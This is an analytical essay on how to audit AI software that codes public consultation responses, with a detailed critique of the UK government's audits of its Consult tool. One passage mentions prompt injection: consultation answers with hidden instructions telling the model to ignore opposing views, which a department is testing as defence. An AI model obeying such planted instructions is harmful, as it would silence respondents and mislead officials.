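There is reason to expect human and AI analyses of the same responses to differ. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), which concerns a virtual-reality training programme, human researchers identified nine themes and two versions of GPT-4o identified six each. Three of the human themes were missing from both GPT-4o lists. The researchers gave more attention to emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the models' themes focused on systems and procedures. In a consultation, the same emphasis could underplay personal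 responses, such as a man's account of his deaf father. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model grouped its material into fewer and larger themes than the human analyst did, and specific objections can be lost in such broad themes.

Matching the software's themes to the coders' requires judgement. The Department for Transport describes a scheme by Player and colleagues with four outcomes: two themes may agree, complement each other or conflict, or a theme may have no counterpart. For a consultation, the person doing the matching should also record when a broad theme has absorbed a specific one, and when the software's label is weaker than the coders', as "Access for deaf patients" would be.

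If the coders find a theme that the software missed, the team can add it to the list and run the mapping again on all the answers to see how common it is. Themes that appear only on the software's list may be real points that the sample happened to miss, so someone should read the answers assigned to such a theme before deleting it.

It is hard to say how much mismatch is normal. The Department for Transport looked for studies comparing lists of themes that separate human teams had drawn from the same data, and found none. An AI that finds 75% of the human themes might therefore be doing poorly, or about as well as a second human team would. If two people made the blind list separately, auditors could compare their lists to estimate the normal mismatch, at least for that consultation.

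The sample has to be large enough for the coders to meet rare views at all. If a share *p* of all answers contains a view, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen answers contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a share *p* of answers contain a view, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that none of the sampled answers contain it. For a view in 0.5% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 598 answers. The number needed for 95% is about three divided by the share, so a view in one answer in 1,000 needs a sample of around 3,000. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total, and the chances are somewhat better in a small consultation.

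A sample is less likely to include every rare view when there are several of them. If ten separate views each appear in 0.5% of answers, a sample of 598 answers has about a 60% chance of including all ten. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,050 answers.

The Department for Transport used 200,000 simulated consultations to build a calculator for choosing how many responses to review. In its published example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, reviewers should start with 120 responses to be 95% confident of seeing every theme, and keep reading if new themes are still appearing. The example assumes that every theme occurs in at least 5% of responses, a threshold suggested by the research company Savanta, and the department notes that the results are sensitive to this assumption. If a view occurs in only 0.5% of responses, a sample of 120 has a 45% chance of including it at least once.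 The calculator is designed for the main themes, so it shouldn't be used as assurance that a sample includes rarer views.

Larger samples take more time to review, although perhaps less than officials fear. Users of the department's tool took an average of 160 minutes to review its themes against 100 responses. At that rate, 598 answers would take about 16 hours per question, and reviewing them blind would probably take longer. That is a lot of time if a routine consultation has 20 questions to check, but it is reasonable for the two or three questions on which the decision depends.

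A coder may also read a view without recognising it, and when tired may file the sentence about the deaf father under accessibility, as the software did. This is the main reason to require a quotation for every point and to postpone grouping until the reading is finished.

### Looking harder where views tend to disappear

A random sample consists mostly of ordinary answers that the software handles well. Auditors can find more errors by oversampling, which means giving some kinds of answers a higher chance of selection.

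A sample audit should check answers that the software marked as giving no reason. In the Scottish test of Consult, some of these answers did give a reason, but it was missing from the theme list. The audit should also check answers with no theme and answers from small but strongly affected groups. When the Department for Transport checked whether its tool was less accurate for some groups, it could draw no conclusions about people aged 70 and over because its test data included only 11 of them.

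Oversampling distorts the totals unless the auditors correct for it. Suppose the software marks 150 of the 1,000 triage answers as giving no reason. The auditors read half of these and a tenth of the other 850. They find the objection about deaf patients in three of the 75 answers marked as giving no reason and in none of the other 85. Each of the three stands for two answers, so the estimate is six people. Without this weighting, the auditors would scale up three in 160 to all 1,000 answers and estimate 19 people.

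Auditors can test the software with planted answers, so that they know in advance what it should find. They write answers expressing a rare view, add them to a copy of the real data and run the software on it. By planting two, eight or 30 versions of the objection about deaf patients, they can find out how many people must raise a point before the software lists it as a separate theme. They can also put the objection at the end of a long answer about something else, or write one version in poor English. The copy must stay separate from the real consultation, and the planted answers should imitate how people write, since a clear paragraph about a single point is easier to code than most real answers.

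The same technique can test for manipulation, such as a response containing hidden instructions for the model to ignore opposing views. The Department for Transport is running these kinds of attacks on its own tool to find weaknesses.

Auditors can check how much of the result is due to chance by processing the same answers several times, with the order shuffled, the instructions reworded or a different company's model. A theme that appears in ten runs out of ten is more reliable than one that appears in four, and human reading is most useful for the unstable themes. The Department for Transport averaged its blind results for theme lists over five runs. It also found that minor changes to the instructions affected the results, and it had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it changed models.

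Model probabilities were a poor substitute for a sample audit. The department examined the probabilities its models assigned to their yes-or-no decisions, hoping to flag doubtful ones. The probabilities were always close to 100%, even for decisions that human reviewers thought were wrong.

Consistent results can still be wrong. The department cites a study by Gilardi and colleagues in which separate runs of ChatGPT agreed about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for trained human coders. But a model that missed the same objection in every run would still be perfectly consistent. Using models from different makers helps somewhat, but they may all miss the same objection, so repeat runs can supplement human coding but not replace it.

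### Correcting the software's counts

If the sample is random, auditors can use the errors they find in it to correct the totals for all the answers, as well as to assess the software.

Software that is right 80% or 90% of the time may still need correcting, because errors that mostly go in one direction don't average out, however many answers there are. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study that used labels that were 90% accurate to estimate a relationship between two variables. The calculated range should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 40% of the time.

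Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for correcting a share:

corrected share = software's share in the uncoded answers − (software's share in the sample − coders' share in the sample)

Suppose 10,500 people answer the question about AI triage, and coders read a random 500 of the answers. The software finds the demand to stop the trial in 18% of the remaining 10,000. In the sample, the software finds it in 84 answers (16.8%), while the coders find it in 141 (28.2%). The software has missed 63 answers and wrongly added six. Its share for the sample is therefore 11.4 percentage points too low, and adding this to the 18% gives a corrected share of 29.4%.

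The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the software's errors vary from one answer to the next. With *n* coded and *N* uncoded answers, the 95% range is

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the software's labels / *N*)

An error here is −1 when the software misses the demand, +1 when it wrongly records the demand, and 0 when it is right. The variance of the errors is about 0.125 and that of the software's labels is about 0.148, which gives a range of 26.2% to 32.6%. The 500 coded answers alone would give 28.2%, with a range of 24.3% to 32.1%. Adding the software's labels makes the estimate as precise as one from about 765 coded answers, which is a useful but modest gain. Correcting the software's errors matters much more, since an official who relied on the software alone would have reported 18%.

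Egami and colleagues developed a more general version, which they call design-based supervised learning. A statistical model learns from the coded sample to predict what label a coder would assign, using the software's label and other information about each answer. For each answer in the sample, the method then divides the difference between the coder's label and the prediction by that answer's chance of selection. If auditors read one answer in 20, each error counts 20 times, and if they read half the answers in an oversampled group, each error there counts twice. The method therefore suits uneven samples like the one described above, as long as every answer had some chance of selection and the auditors know what it was.

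They tested this correction on texts that people had already labelled. In one set, about misinformation, a language model labelled 78% of the texts correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by nine percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed almost all of this bias. The corrected estimate was still typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the human labels alone. Here too, most of the improvement came from the human labels, and the model added a little.

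Very poor software labels can make the original formula less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) refines the formula by giving the software's labels more weight the better they turn out to be.

For a theme that isn't on the list, the software's share is zero everywhere, so the formula returns the coders' share in the sample. Officials would learn that the view exists and roughly how common it is, but a view that the coders didn't find in the sample would still be estimated at zero.

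All of these methods also treat the human coding as correct, except the one by Chew and Williams, which relies on the adjudicator instead. If the coders make the same mistakes as the software, the correction will not remove those mistakes, and the range around the estimate will not account for them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that corrections of this kind reduce the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but do not explicitly control the risk of missing a real one. An audit that finds no difference between disabled and other respondents may therefore just have been too small.

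Even a perfectly corrected share still describes only the people who chose to respond.

### Testing for slant when the consultation is about AI

When a government consults on regulating AI, the audit should also compare the software's error rates for people who want more regulation and people who want less. In the disability benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI already compared Consult's error rates for people with and without a disability. The Department for Transport made similar comparisons for its own tool by characteristics such as age and ethnicity.

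Suppose a government asks whether companies should need a licence to release powerful AI models. Blind coders review a random sample of answers from each side and find that the software missed 20% of the points made by supporters of licensing and 12% of those made by opponents.

The gap alone doesn't prove a slant, because the answers may differ in other ways. Supporters might write longer and angrier answers, while most opponents might be companies that send neat numbered lists. The auditors should compare answers of similar length with a similar number of points, and analyse campaign responses separately. The coders may also have opinions about AI, and those who sympathise with the supporters may find points in supporters' answers that a neutral reader would not. Auditors can check for this by using coders with different views and reporting the gap for each coder.

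The next step is to run the same software on a consultation in which AI companies have no obvious stake, such as one on licensing cosmetic clinics. If it misses 14% of the points made by supporters of licensing and 13% of those made by opponents, the gap is one percentage point, and the gap on AI is seven percentage points larger than it should be. If the gap on cosmetic clinics is about eight percentage points, the software probably handles demands for regulation badly whatever the subject, which would be worth fixing but would have little to do with who made the model.

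Comparing models from different companies can narrow down why views are missing or miscounted. Auditors would give the same consultation answers and theme list to models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If only one company's model misses or miscounts a view, that suggests the cause is something about that model. If they all do, the cause is harder to identify, because it could be the companies' shared interest in how governments regulate AI or the similar text they train their models on. A model from a university or another body with nothing to sell would be a useful comparison, although it might have learned from the same text.

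Auditors can test more precisely whether a model favours its maker by comparing how different companies' models handle complaints about those companies. If Google's model misses more complaints about Google than OpenAI's model does, and OpenAI's model misses more complaints about OpenAI than Google's does, the difficulty of the answers can't explain both results. Auditors can also change only the company name in an answer. For example, they can replace "Google" in "Google used my photographs without asking" with "OpenAI" or an invented company, and check whether the model assigns a different theme. A consistent difference must come from the name, because the rest of the answer is the same.

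The theme list needs the same check as the mapping. Once the coders have drawn up their blind list, the auditors can count how many of the missing themes came mainly from supporters of regulation and how many from opponents. They can also ask readers who don't know which list is which to compare the labels. A label such as "Concerns about remuneration" in place of "Companies took work without paying" would suggest softening. If this happened mostly to one side's demands, error rates for the mapping would not reveal it.

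These comparisons need larger samples than an ordinary audit. Auditors need roughly 330 points from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 20% and 12%. To detect that the gap is seven percentage points larger in the consultation on AI than in the one on cosmetic clinics, they need about 800 points from each side in each consultation. One department is unlikely to do this for every consultation, but a central team could do it once for each new model and publish the results.

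The auditors should decide what counts as a warning sign before they see any results. A reasonable rule would require a gap at least five points larger on AI than on the comparison topic, with a 95% range that excludes zero. The gap should also favour the same side in nearly every repeat run, including runs with reworded instructions and shuffled answers, and appear in a second consultation on AI. One gap in one run is weak evidence, because an auditor who makes 20 comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance.

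If only one maker's model shows the pattern, the department can switch to another maker's model and repeat the test. If every model shows it, people should code the answers to the disputed questions. Officials would need to act on the slant in either case, though neither result would show that a company intended it.

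## What the UK government's audits of Consult found

The Incubator for AI ran four audits of Consult between 2024 and August 2025 and has published the results. In the three later audits, officials checked the themes Consult had assigned to each answer and corrected them where they disagreed. They made no changes for between 60% and 73% of the answers. In the first audit, two advisers apparently coded the answers without seeing Consult's work, and both matched a senior colleague's judgement more often than Consult did.

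### The 2024 trial

The Incubator for AI finished its first comparison of Consult with human reviewers in November 2024, using answers from a past consultation. Two policy advisers who had worked on the original analysis each read 200 answers to each of three questions. They marked whether each answer was relevant, whether it was for or against the proposal, and which themes it contained. A senior adviser also coded the answers, and the team treated that coding as correct.

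Consult's judgements of relevance matched the senior adviser's roughly 95% of the time. It kept some answers that people would have discarded, which is the safer mistake if the aim is to avoid losing views. Its judgements of support and opposition matched the senior adviser's about 85% of the time, similar to the rate of agreement between the two advisers. Consult and the senior adviser differed on which side the person was on in around one answer in seven.

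Assigning themes was harder. Consult chose exactly the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, while the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. Consult was therefore at least eight percentage points behind both, although the Incubator for AI describes it as worse than one adviser and comparable with the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with 600 answers.

The two advisers assigned the same themes as each other only 62% of the time, so Consult differed from the senior adviser no more than the advisers differed from each other, which counts in its favour. But a department choosing between Consult and an adviser would want to know which comes closer to the person whose judgement it trusts, and the advisers came closer to the senior adviser than Consult did. They may have had an advantage, since people who work on the same policy probably share assumptions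 about what each theme means.

Exact matching is a harsh test, because someone who finds three themes out of four scores no better than someone who finds none. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other. This was probably the same trial, because the reviewers' rate of exact matches was also 62%.

In 29 of their 1,200 readings, the advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult made none. At the advisers' rate, a consultation with tens of thousands of answers would have hundreds recorded wrongly.

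The team tested theme generation separately. It created fictional respondents with known views, generated their answers and checked whether Consult found the themes. It concluded that Consult's lists of themes were representative and that poor spelling and grammar did not affect them much.

Themes are probably much easier to find in invented answers than in real ones. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which Francis and colleagues tested 20 language models on this task. Each model found between 46% and 80% of the themes that people had identified in real answers, and the models did much better on answers that a language model had written. Real people hint, change the subject and make several complaints in one sentence, while a fictional respondent makes the point it was created to make. Consult's success on the invented answers is therefore weak evidence that it would notice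 a rare objection in a real consultation.

### Scotland

The second audit covered the Scottish Government's consultation on cosmetic procedures, which had just over 2,000 responses and six open questions. Six officials divided the answers between them, so only one person checked each answer. They saw the themes Consult had assigned and could add or remove themes.

Consult's average F1 score was 0.76, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 0.77. The officials made no changes to 60% of the answers.

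Makinson and colleagues compare this with the 0.81 agreement between two people in the earlier evaluation, which they call only slightly higher. But if that evaluation was the 2024 trial, Consult scored lower on an easier test, because the Scottish officials were correcting its version, while the two people in the trial had coded the answers separately. The Scottish answers may have been harder to code, though, since some questions had as many as 18 themes.

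The officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed a theme more than twice as often as it wrongly assigned one. The true imbalance may be larger, because officials could see a wrongly ticked theme on the screen but had to consider every unticked theme on the list to notice a missing one.

Makinson and colleagues publish full counts for question 2 only. They are enough to calculate recall for each theme, taking the officials' version as correct:

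| Theme | Consult's count | Added by officials | Removed by officials | Officials' count | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 | 79% |
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 | 94% |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 | 75% |
| E | 68 | 17 | 11 | 74 | 77% |
| F | 53 | 29 | 11 | 71 | 59% |
| D | 61 | 14 | 13 | 62 | 77% |
| G | 41 | 21 | 5 | 57 | 63% |
| I | 16 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 62% |
| H | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 92% |
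| J | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 50% |

Consult found 83% of the mentions of the three most common themes but only 69% of the mentions of the other seven. Some of these numbers are tiny, and theme J's 50% could easily be due to chance. Still, Consult was more likely to miss a respondent's point on this question if it was a less common one, and the average F1 score doesn't show this.

#### Did the errors change the rankings?

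According to Makinson and colleagues, the differences between Consult and the officials had a "negligible impact" on the rankings of themes. They give the example of question 2, where the top three themes stayed the same.

The same three themes were at the top, but in a different order. Consult put A first, 41 mentions ahead of B, but after the officials' corrections B was first, 79 mentions ahead of A. A department that relied on Consult alone would have named the wrong theme as the most common.

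Question 2 also had the least movement, with no theme moving more than one place. Makinson and colleagues chose it because it had the fewest themes. In four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places. One of these was question 6, where a theme moved four places in a table of only 12 themes.

On average, themes moved between 0.4 and 1.25 places in the rankings, depending on the question, and only four of the 87 themes moved more than two places. "Negligible" is a reasonable description for an official who wants a general idea of what people raised. It is a poor one for the four themes that moved furthest, especially as the same evaluation treats rankings as the main influence on policy recommendations.

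Without the counts for the other questions, readers can't tell whether a theme that moved five places had lost half its mentions or was nearly tied with its neighbours.

Readers also can't tell which views were affected, because the published tables identify themes only by letter. Consult overcounted theme A by 27% and undercounted theme B by 16%. If one is a demand for stricter rules and the other a plea to spare small salons, the error would have helped one side. Consult may instead have confused two similar themes and put B's answers under A, which would matter less. Publishing the theme names would have helped readers judge this without identifying any respondent.

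Makinson and colleagues see an advantage in the errors being concentrated in a few themes. Theme A accounted for more than half of the removals on question 2 and theme B for almost a third of the additions, so better descriptions of these two themes might fix much of the problem. But someone must first code enough answers by hand to identify them.

#### Gaps in the theme list

The officials used "Other", the label for reasons not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. The officials added it to 14% of the answers.

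When the officials looked at these answers again, they thought Consult's first, longer list would have covered most of them. If the officials were right, Consult had found the points, which then disappeared when the software condensed the list or the officials revised it. Keeping more of the long list might solve that, but better theme mapping would not.

### The water review

The government announced its audit for the Independent Water Commission as evidence that Consult was at least as accurate as people. The commission's call for evidence was far larger than the Scottish consultation, but Consult did not handle all of it. The Independent Water Commission received 50,114 responses by these routes:

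| Route | Responses | How the commission analysed them |
|---|---|---|
| Official online form | 1,605 | Consult helped to sort the open answers |
| Email and post | 164 | Consult for those that followed the questionnaire; policy experts read the others |
| Joint survey by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage | 28,458 | Combined with the official answers where the questions matched, otherwise analysed separately |
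| Survey by the campaign group Organise | 15,741 | Combined with the official answers where the questions matched, otherwise analysed separately |
| Separate "Ocean Activist" survey by Surfers Against Sewage | 3,176 | No full analysis; the commission considered the organisers' summary |
| Template email organised by the conservation group WildFish | 970 | The commission summarised the shared text |

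The last two groups add up to 4,146 responses, so at most about 46,000 of the 50,114 can have gone through Consult. The Organise questions that the commission analysed separately all had set options, so no AI was needed to interpret the answers. The government's claim that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses is therefore somewhat overstated.

It could be true of answers, however, because one response may answer several open questions. Five open questions received 55,729 answers in total. Some of those questions appeared only in the joint campaign survey, and the commission doesn't say whether it used Consult for them.

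#### What the sample covered

The commission's evaluation compared Consult with two groups of human reviewers. The UK government reports that Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, compared with 0.74 between the two groups.

In *Insights*, a list of its own publications, the Incubator for AI reports that reviewers who could see Consult's suggestions left them unchanged for 64% to 69% of the responses. This tested how often people correct Consult. Blind coding would probably have produced lower scores, as it did for the transport department's tool.

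In its interim summary of June 2025, the Independent Water Commission described the evaluation as covering "a sample of responses" and promised more detail in its final report. The final summary, published in July, repeats the description but gives no sample size.

*Insights* dates the evaluation to 15 April 2025, eight days before the call for evidence closed. If that date is right, the sample cannot have been random across all the responses, because some had not arrived yet. The biggest concern is the campaign answers, which the organisers of the joint survey sent to the commission as a single dataset. The audit may have included few or none of them. Consult may therefore have mostly processed the kind of answer that the audit covered least, since the joint survey supplied 13,268 of the 14,756 answers on who should decide the priorities for the water system.

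Outsiders can't simply repeat the audit unless someone publishes the responses. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*, the government left the commission to decide whether to publish them.

#### Why 83% and 55% are not comparable

According to the government's announcement, Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

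Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. If Consult matched each group 59% of the time and the matches were independent, it would match neither group 17% of the time (41% × 41%) and at least one of them 83% of the time. Consult could therefore have reached the government's figure by matching each group only slightly more often than the groups matched each other (55%).

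A fairer comparison sets 64% and 69% against 55%. If these are the rates at which Consult matched the two groups on the same answers, the other figures follow:

- Both groups matched Consult on about 50% of the answers (64% + 69% − 83%).
- Only one group matched Consult on about 33%.
- Both groups agreed on a different set of themes from Consult on about 5% (55% − 50%).
- Consult and the two groups all gave different sets of themes on about 12%.

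If each group also had two chances, one to match Consult and one to match the other group, the groups would score about 69% and 74%, compared with Consult's 83%. Consult is still ahead, but by much less than the announcement suggested.

But the design of the audit favours Consult even in this comparison. Suppose two editors separately correct the same draft, and each changes a third of the sentences. Unless they mostly make the same corrections, both edited versions will be closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is mediocre. Consult supplied the draft in the water audit, so its higher agreement with people is roughly what we should expect, whether or not it codes better than they do.

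The 5% is more informative, and it is encouraging for Consult. If the software were making many obvious mistakes, the two groups should often have corrected them in the same way, and they rarely did. But the figure counts only answers where the groups ended up with identical sets of themes. It would leave out an answer where both groups added the same missing theme but disagreed about another one.

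The Department for Transport also reports that reviewers in the water audit added new themes for around 12% of responses. If these themes were missing from the theme list, the list had gaps about as large as those in the Scottish one. They could also have been themes on the list that Consult had failed to assign to those responses.

#### One question, two theme lists

The commission's published summary contains a result that an audit of theme mapping could not explain. When the official form asked what role the government could play in providing strategic direction for the water industry, 28% of the 1,112 answers mentioned nationalisation, making it the top theme.

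The question in the joint campaign survey had the same wording, at least as the commission prints it, and received 13,330 answers. Among these, the top theme was "Human rights and universal access", at 47%, and nationalisation was not in the top five.

Such low interest in nationalisation would be surprising among people who answered a survey by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. "Public ownership and nationalisation" came up in 12% of the answers to another question in the same survey, about water bills and investment. One possible explanation is that many people wrote something like "water is a human right and nobody should profit from it", and the label covered only the first half. The campaign may also have encouraged people to write about human rights.

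The commission lists only the top five themes for each question, so readers can't see whether nationalisation came sixth or was merged into another theme. If it was merged, human reviewers working from the same list would have assigned those responses to that theme too, and Consult's F1 score would still have been high.

A theme's label can also change while its percentage stays the same. In the interim summary, the third theme on the official version of this question was "Providing stronger long-term strategic direction", at 17%. In the final summary, the third theme was "Government leadership and comprehensive strategic planning", also at 17%, and "Long-term strategic direction" came fourth at 15%. The change may have been a correction, but the commission doesn't explain it.

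### Disability benefits

The largest audit covered Pathways to Work, the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on health and disability benefits. The consultation received 47,983 responses, according to FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation*. The department wanted to know whether Consult was good enough before using it on all the responses.

The Incubator for AI had 125 people review 87,738 answers to 17 questions, in two phases. In the first, two people separately reviewed Consult's themes for the same 1,000 answers to each question. In the second, one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738 answers.

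Consult had an F1 score of 0.816 in the second phase, and reviewers left 73% of the answers unchanged. The reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other, since pairs of reviewers had an F1 score of 0.710 and agreed exactly on 65% of the answers.

The figure for Consult comes from the second phase, and the one for the reviewers comes from the first. Between the phases, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. If this made the themes clearer and easier to apply, two people might also have agreed more often by the second phase, but nobody measured that. As in the water audit, people were also correcting a draft that Consult had supplied.

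Results for a separate set of campaign answers show how much the phase can matter. The campaign, run through another organisation's website, asked people, for example, how losing personal independence payment, a disability benefit, would affect their lives. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, slightly lower than the 0.48 or so that the reviewers scored against each other. The ranges around some of these scores overlapped.

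In the second phase, Consult's score on the campaign answers rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI takes the two results together as a sign that Consult matches the usual agreement between people and may surpass it. But the score almost doubled between phases, which probably reflects the themes or the procedure more than any advantage Consult has over people. Only in the first phase did Consult and two people judge the same campaign answers, and Consult did not do better than they did.

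The low scores in that phase also cast doubt on the counts. When people describe what losing a benefit would do to them, even two human readers may disagree on most of the themes. A table reporting one theme at 21% and another at 18% would suggest far more precision than anyone's coding can support.

#### Stronger evidence on rankings and disability

Some of the evidence from this audit is better than in the earlier ones because it addresses the weakness in the timing of the water audit. The department had started using Consult before the consultation closed, so the themes might not have suited later answers. After it closed, reviewers checked another 200 answers to each question. Consult's F1 score was 0.849, so there was no sign that the theme list had become outdated. However, these reviewers could see Consult's themes too.

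Rankings were also more stable than in Scotland, although the comparison is not quite fair because the Scottish rankings included rare themes. Of the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of the answers to a question, only four moved more than two places, and none moved more than three. In five of the 17 questions, no theme moved at all. This is good evidence that the order of common themes would have been much the same if officials had corrected every answer.

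Consult performed about equally well on answers from people with and without a disability, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815. Reviewers marked "None of the above", which they used for points missing from the list, on 4.41% of answers from people with a disability, 4.39% of those from people without one, and 5.80% of those from people who preferred not to say.

This largely rules out a big difference between the two groups overall. But the form recorded only whether people had a health condition or disability, so "yes" covers everything from asthma to severe learning disabilities. A person whose disability makes writing difficult could still be at a disadvantage without changing the average much.

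Across all respondents, reviewers marked about 3,200 answers in the second phase (4.5%) as "None of the above". The Incubator for AI concludes that the list missed no common themes. That seems right, but those answers could easily include the same uncommon objection from a few hundred people.

Reviewers again added themes more often (19,047 times) than they removed them (6,498 times). The Incubator for AI thinks that people were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. That may be so, but officials would see lower counts whether Consult was too strict or failed to notice a point. Both audits that report these figures found this imbalance, so Consult's uncorrected totals are probably somewhat low overall, with large exceptions such as theme A in Scotland.

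### How good were the people Consult was compared with?

The four audits used different consultations and different reviewers, so their scores are not directly comparable. Side by side, however, they show that both the software's scores and the human benchmark changed:

| Audit | Could reviewers see Consult's themes? | Consult and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | Apparently not | 62% identical | 62% identical, F1 probably 0.81 |
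| Scotland | Yes | F1 0.76, 60% identical | Not measured |
| Water review | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82, 64–69% identical | F1 0.74, 55% identical |
| Disability benefits | Yes | F1 0.816, 73% identical | F1 0.710, 65% identical |

Consult's F1 score rose from 0.76 to about 0.82, while the human score it was compared with fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Consult's best score would have roughly matched that of the two advisers in the 2024 trial.

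Some of that fall may be due to harder consultations, which would have made the task harder for Consult as well. The size of the team probably also contributed, since two advisers who have already analysed a consultation together will usually agree more than people drawn from a team of 125. Large departments use big teams, so 0.71 may be a realistic benchmark for a big consultation, but it is too low for a smaller one that two experienced officials could read themselves.

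#### Who marks the work

The Incubator for AI built Consult, helped to evaluate it and published the results. It has been fairly open about the tool's weaknesses. The published results include the gap in the use of "Other", the low scores on the campaign answers and the trial in which both advisers did better than Consult. The code is also public.

The government's choices of comparison are less even-handed. Its example from Scotland was question 2, which showed the least movement, its announcement about the water review gave Consult two chances to agree with someone, and its headline from the benefits audit compared two different phases. Each choice has an innocent explanation (question 2, for instance, was the shortest to print). But all three made Consult look better, and an evaluator with no stake in the tool might have chosen differently.

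#### Mapping got most of the attention

The audits tested theme mapping much more thoroughly than theme generation. The evidence on generation consists of invented answers in 2024, officials' opinions of the list of themes in Scotland, and how often reviewers decided that an answer didn't fit the list. The Incubator for AI did not report, in any of the four audits, having people draw up their own list from the same answers without seeing Consult's. The Department for Transport did this for its own tool, which missed a quarter of the themes that people had identified.

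The audits provide reasonable evidence that Consult can apply an agreed list of themes, but much less evidence about what the list leaves out. The published results are reassuring for someone with a common complaint about benefit cuts. They give little indication of whether a summary would include the point about deaf patients that eight people make in the invented consultation on AI triage.

#### "People disagree too"

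Makinson and colleagues mainly reply to criticism of the scores by arguing that coding is subjective. With no correct answer available, Consult can only be compared with another person's opinion, and two people often disagree, so even a perfect reader would not score 1.

It would be unfair to count every correction as a mistake by Consult. In the water audit, the two groups agreed with each other against Consult on only about one answer in 20, which suggests that many of the differences were matters of judgement.

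But subjectivity doesn't explain everything. Reviewers added themes two to three times as often as they removed them. Additions and removals should roughly balance if reviewers and Consult read ambiguous answers differently, with no general tendency either way. Subjectivity alone also doesn't explain why the two advisers in 2024 both matched the senior adviser more closely than Consult did, because all three were compared with the same person's opinion.

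The reply also works best for individual answers, where reasonable people can disagree about whether a sentence belongs under one theme or another. When a whole team's corrections move a theme from first place to second, it is more likely that Consult consistently applies the theme differently from the officials. Officials can settle that by agreeing on a clearer description of the theme.

#### Nothing new in 2026

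The published evidence is now more than a year old. *Insights*, as archived on 2 July 2026, lists a May evaluation of another government AI tool but no 2026 evaluation of Consult. The latest Consult evaluation it lists is dated 1 September 2025 and covers a call for evidence on digital inclusion that received 800 responses. Policy teams trusted the theme mapping and found the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the full report.

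In September 2026, the government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still cited the Scottish scores to show what Consult could do. By then the government had used the tool on the children's online safety consultation, and the code had changed. A newer model may well do better than the one tested in Scotland, but the published scores don't show whether it does.

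## How officials check the software's work

The UK government relies mainly on officials checking the software's work to avoid losing respondents' views. The Incubator for AI describes Consult's output as a guide that civil servants can use in a consultation report once they have quality-assured it. In its May 2025 announcement, the government promised that officials would "always review the themes" and how Consult had sorted the answers into them. The protection this gives depends on what officials do when they see an answer with its themes already ticked. The fullest evidence on this comes from the Scottish test.

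### What checking looked like in Scotland

The Scottish officials first revised and signed off the list of themes, and later checked the themes that Consult had assigned to every answer. Makinson and colleagues observed four officials during the sign-off, surveyed four, and held interviews or usability sessions with five. The group was small, and some officials may have held back criticism because the people questioning them came from the team that built Consult.

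Checking an answer took a median of 23 seconds, and officials finished 77% of the answers in under a minute. In the disability benefits audit, the Incubator for AI recorded a median of 19 seconds. Both figures come from a log of when each answer first appeared on a reviewer's screen, so they include any interruptions. Reviewers spent more time on longer answers and on those where they changed more themes:

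| Time spent | Scotland: average words | Scotland: average changes | Benefits: average words | Benefits: average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.40 |
| 5–10 seconds | 20 | 0.26 | 21 | 0.39 |
| 10–20 seconds | 35 | 0.49 | 33 | 0.53 |
| 20–30 seconds | 48 | 0.81 | 44 | 0.64 |
| 30–40 seconds | 68 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.69 |
| 40–60 seconds | 90 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Over 60 seconds | 138 | 1.10 | 70 | 0.72 |

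Makinson and colleagues take this as a sign that officials gave complex answers the time they needed. The officials weren't approving everything unread. But at a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a 48-word answer takes 12 seconds to read, which leaves 8 to 18 seconds to compare it with as many as 18 themes. That is enough time to notice that a ticked theme is wrong, but not much to decide whether each of a dozen unticked themes also applies, and missing a theme was Consult's more common mistake.

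In the benefits audit, reviewers who spent less than five seconds on an answer still changed 0.4 themes on average, almost six times as many as in Scotland. They may have memorized the list or been in a hurry, or the log may have missed some of their time.

### Signing off the themes

Officials found signing off the theme list exhausting. Each round of revisions was as difficult as the last, every change produced new documents to keep track of, and the job took longer than they had expected. They also feared that they couldn't edit the themes after sign-off, so they felt the list had to be perfect. Three example answers per theme were too few to judge whether a theme was sound, so the team raised the number to ten. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, although they pointed out that drawing up a list without Consult is tiring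 too.

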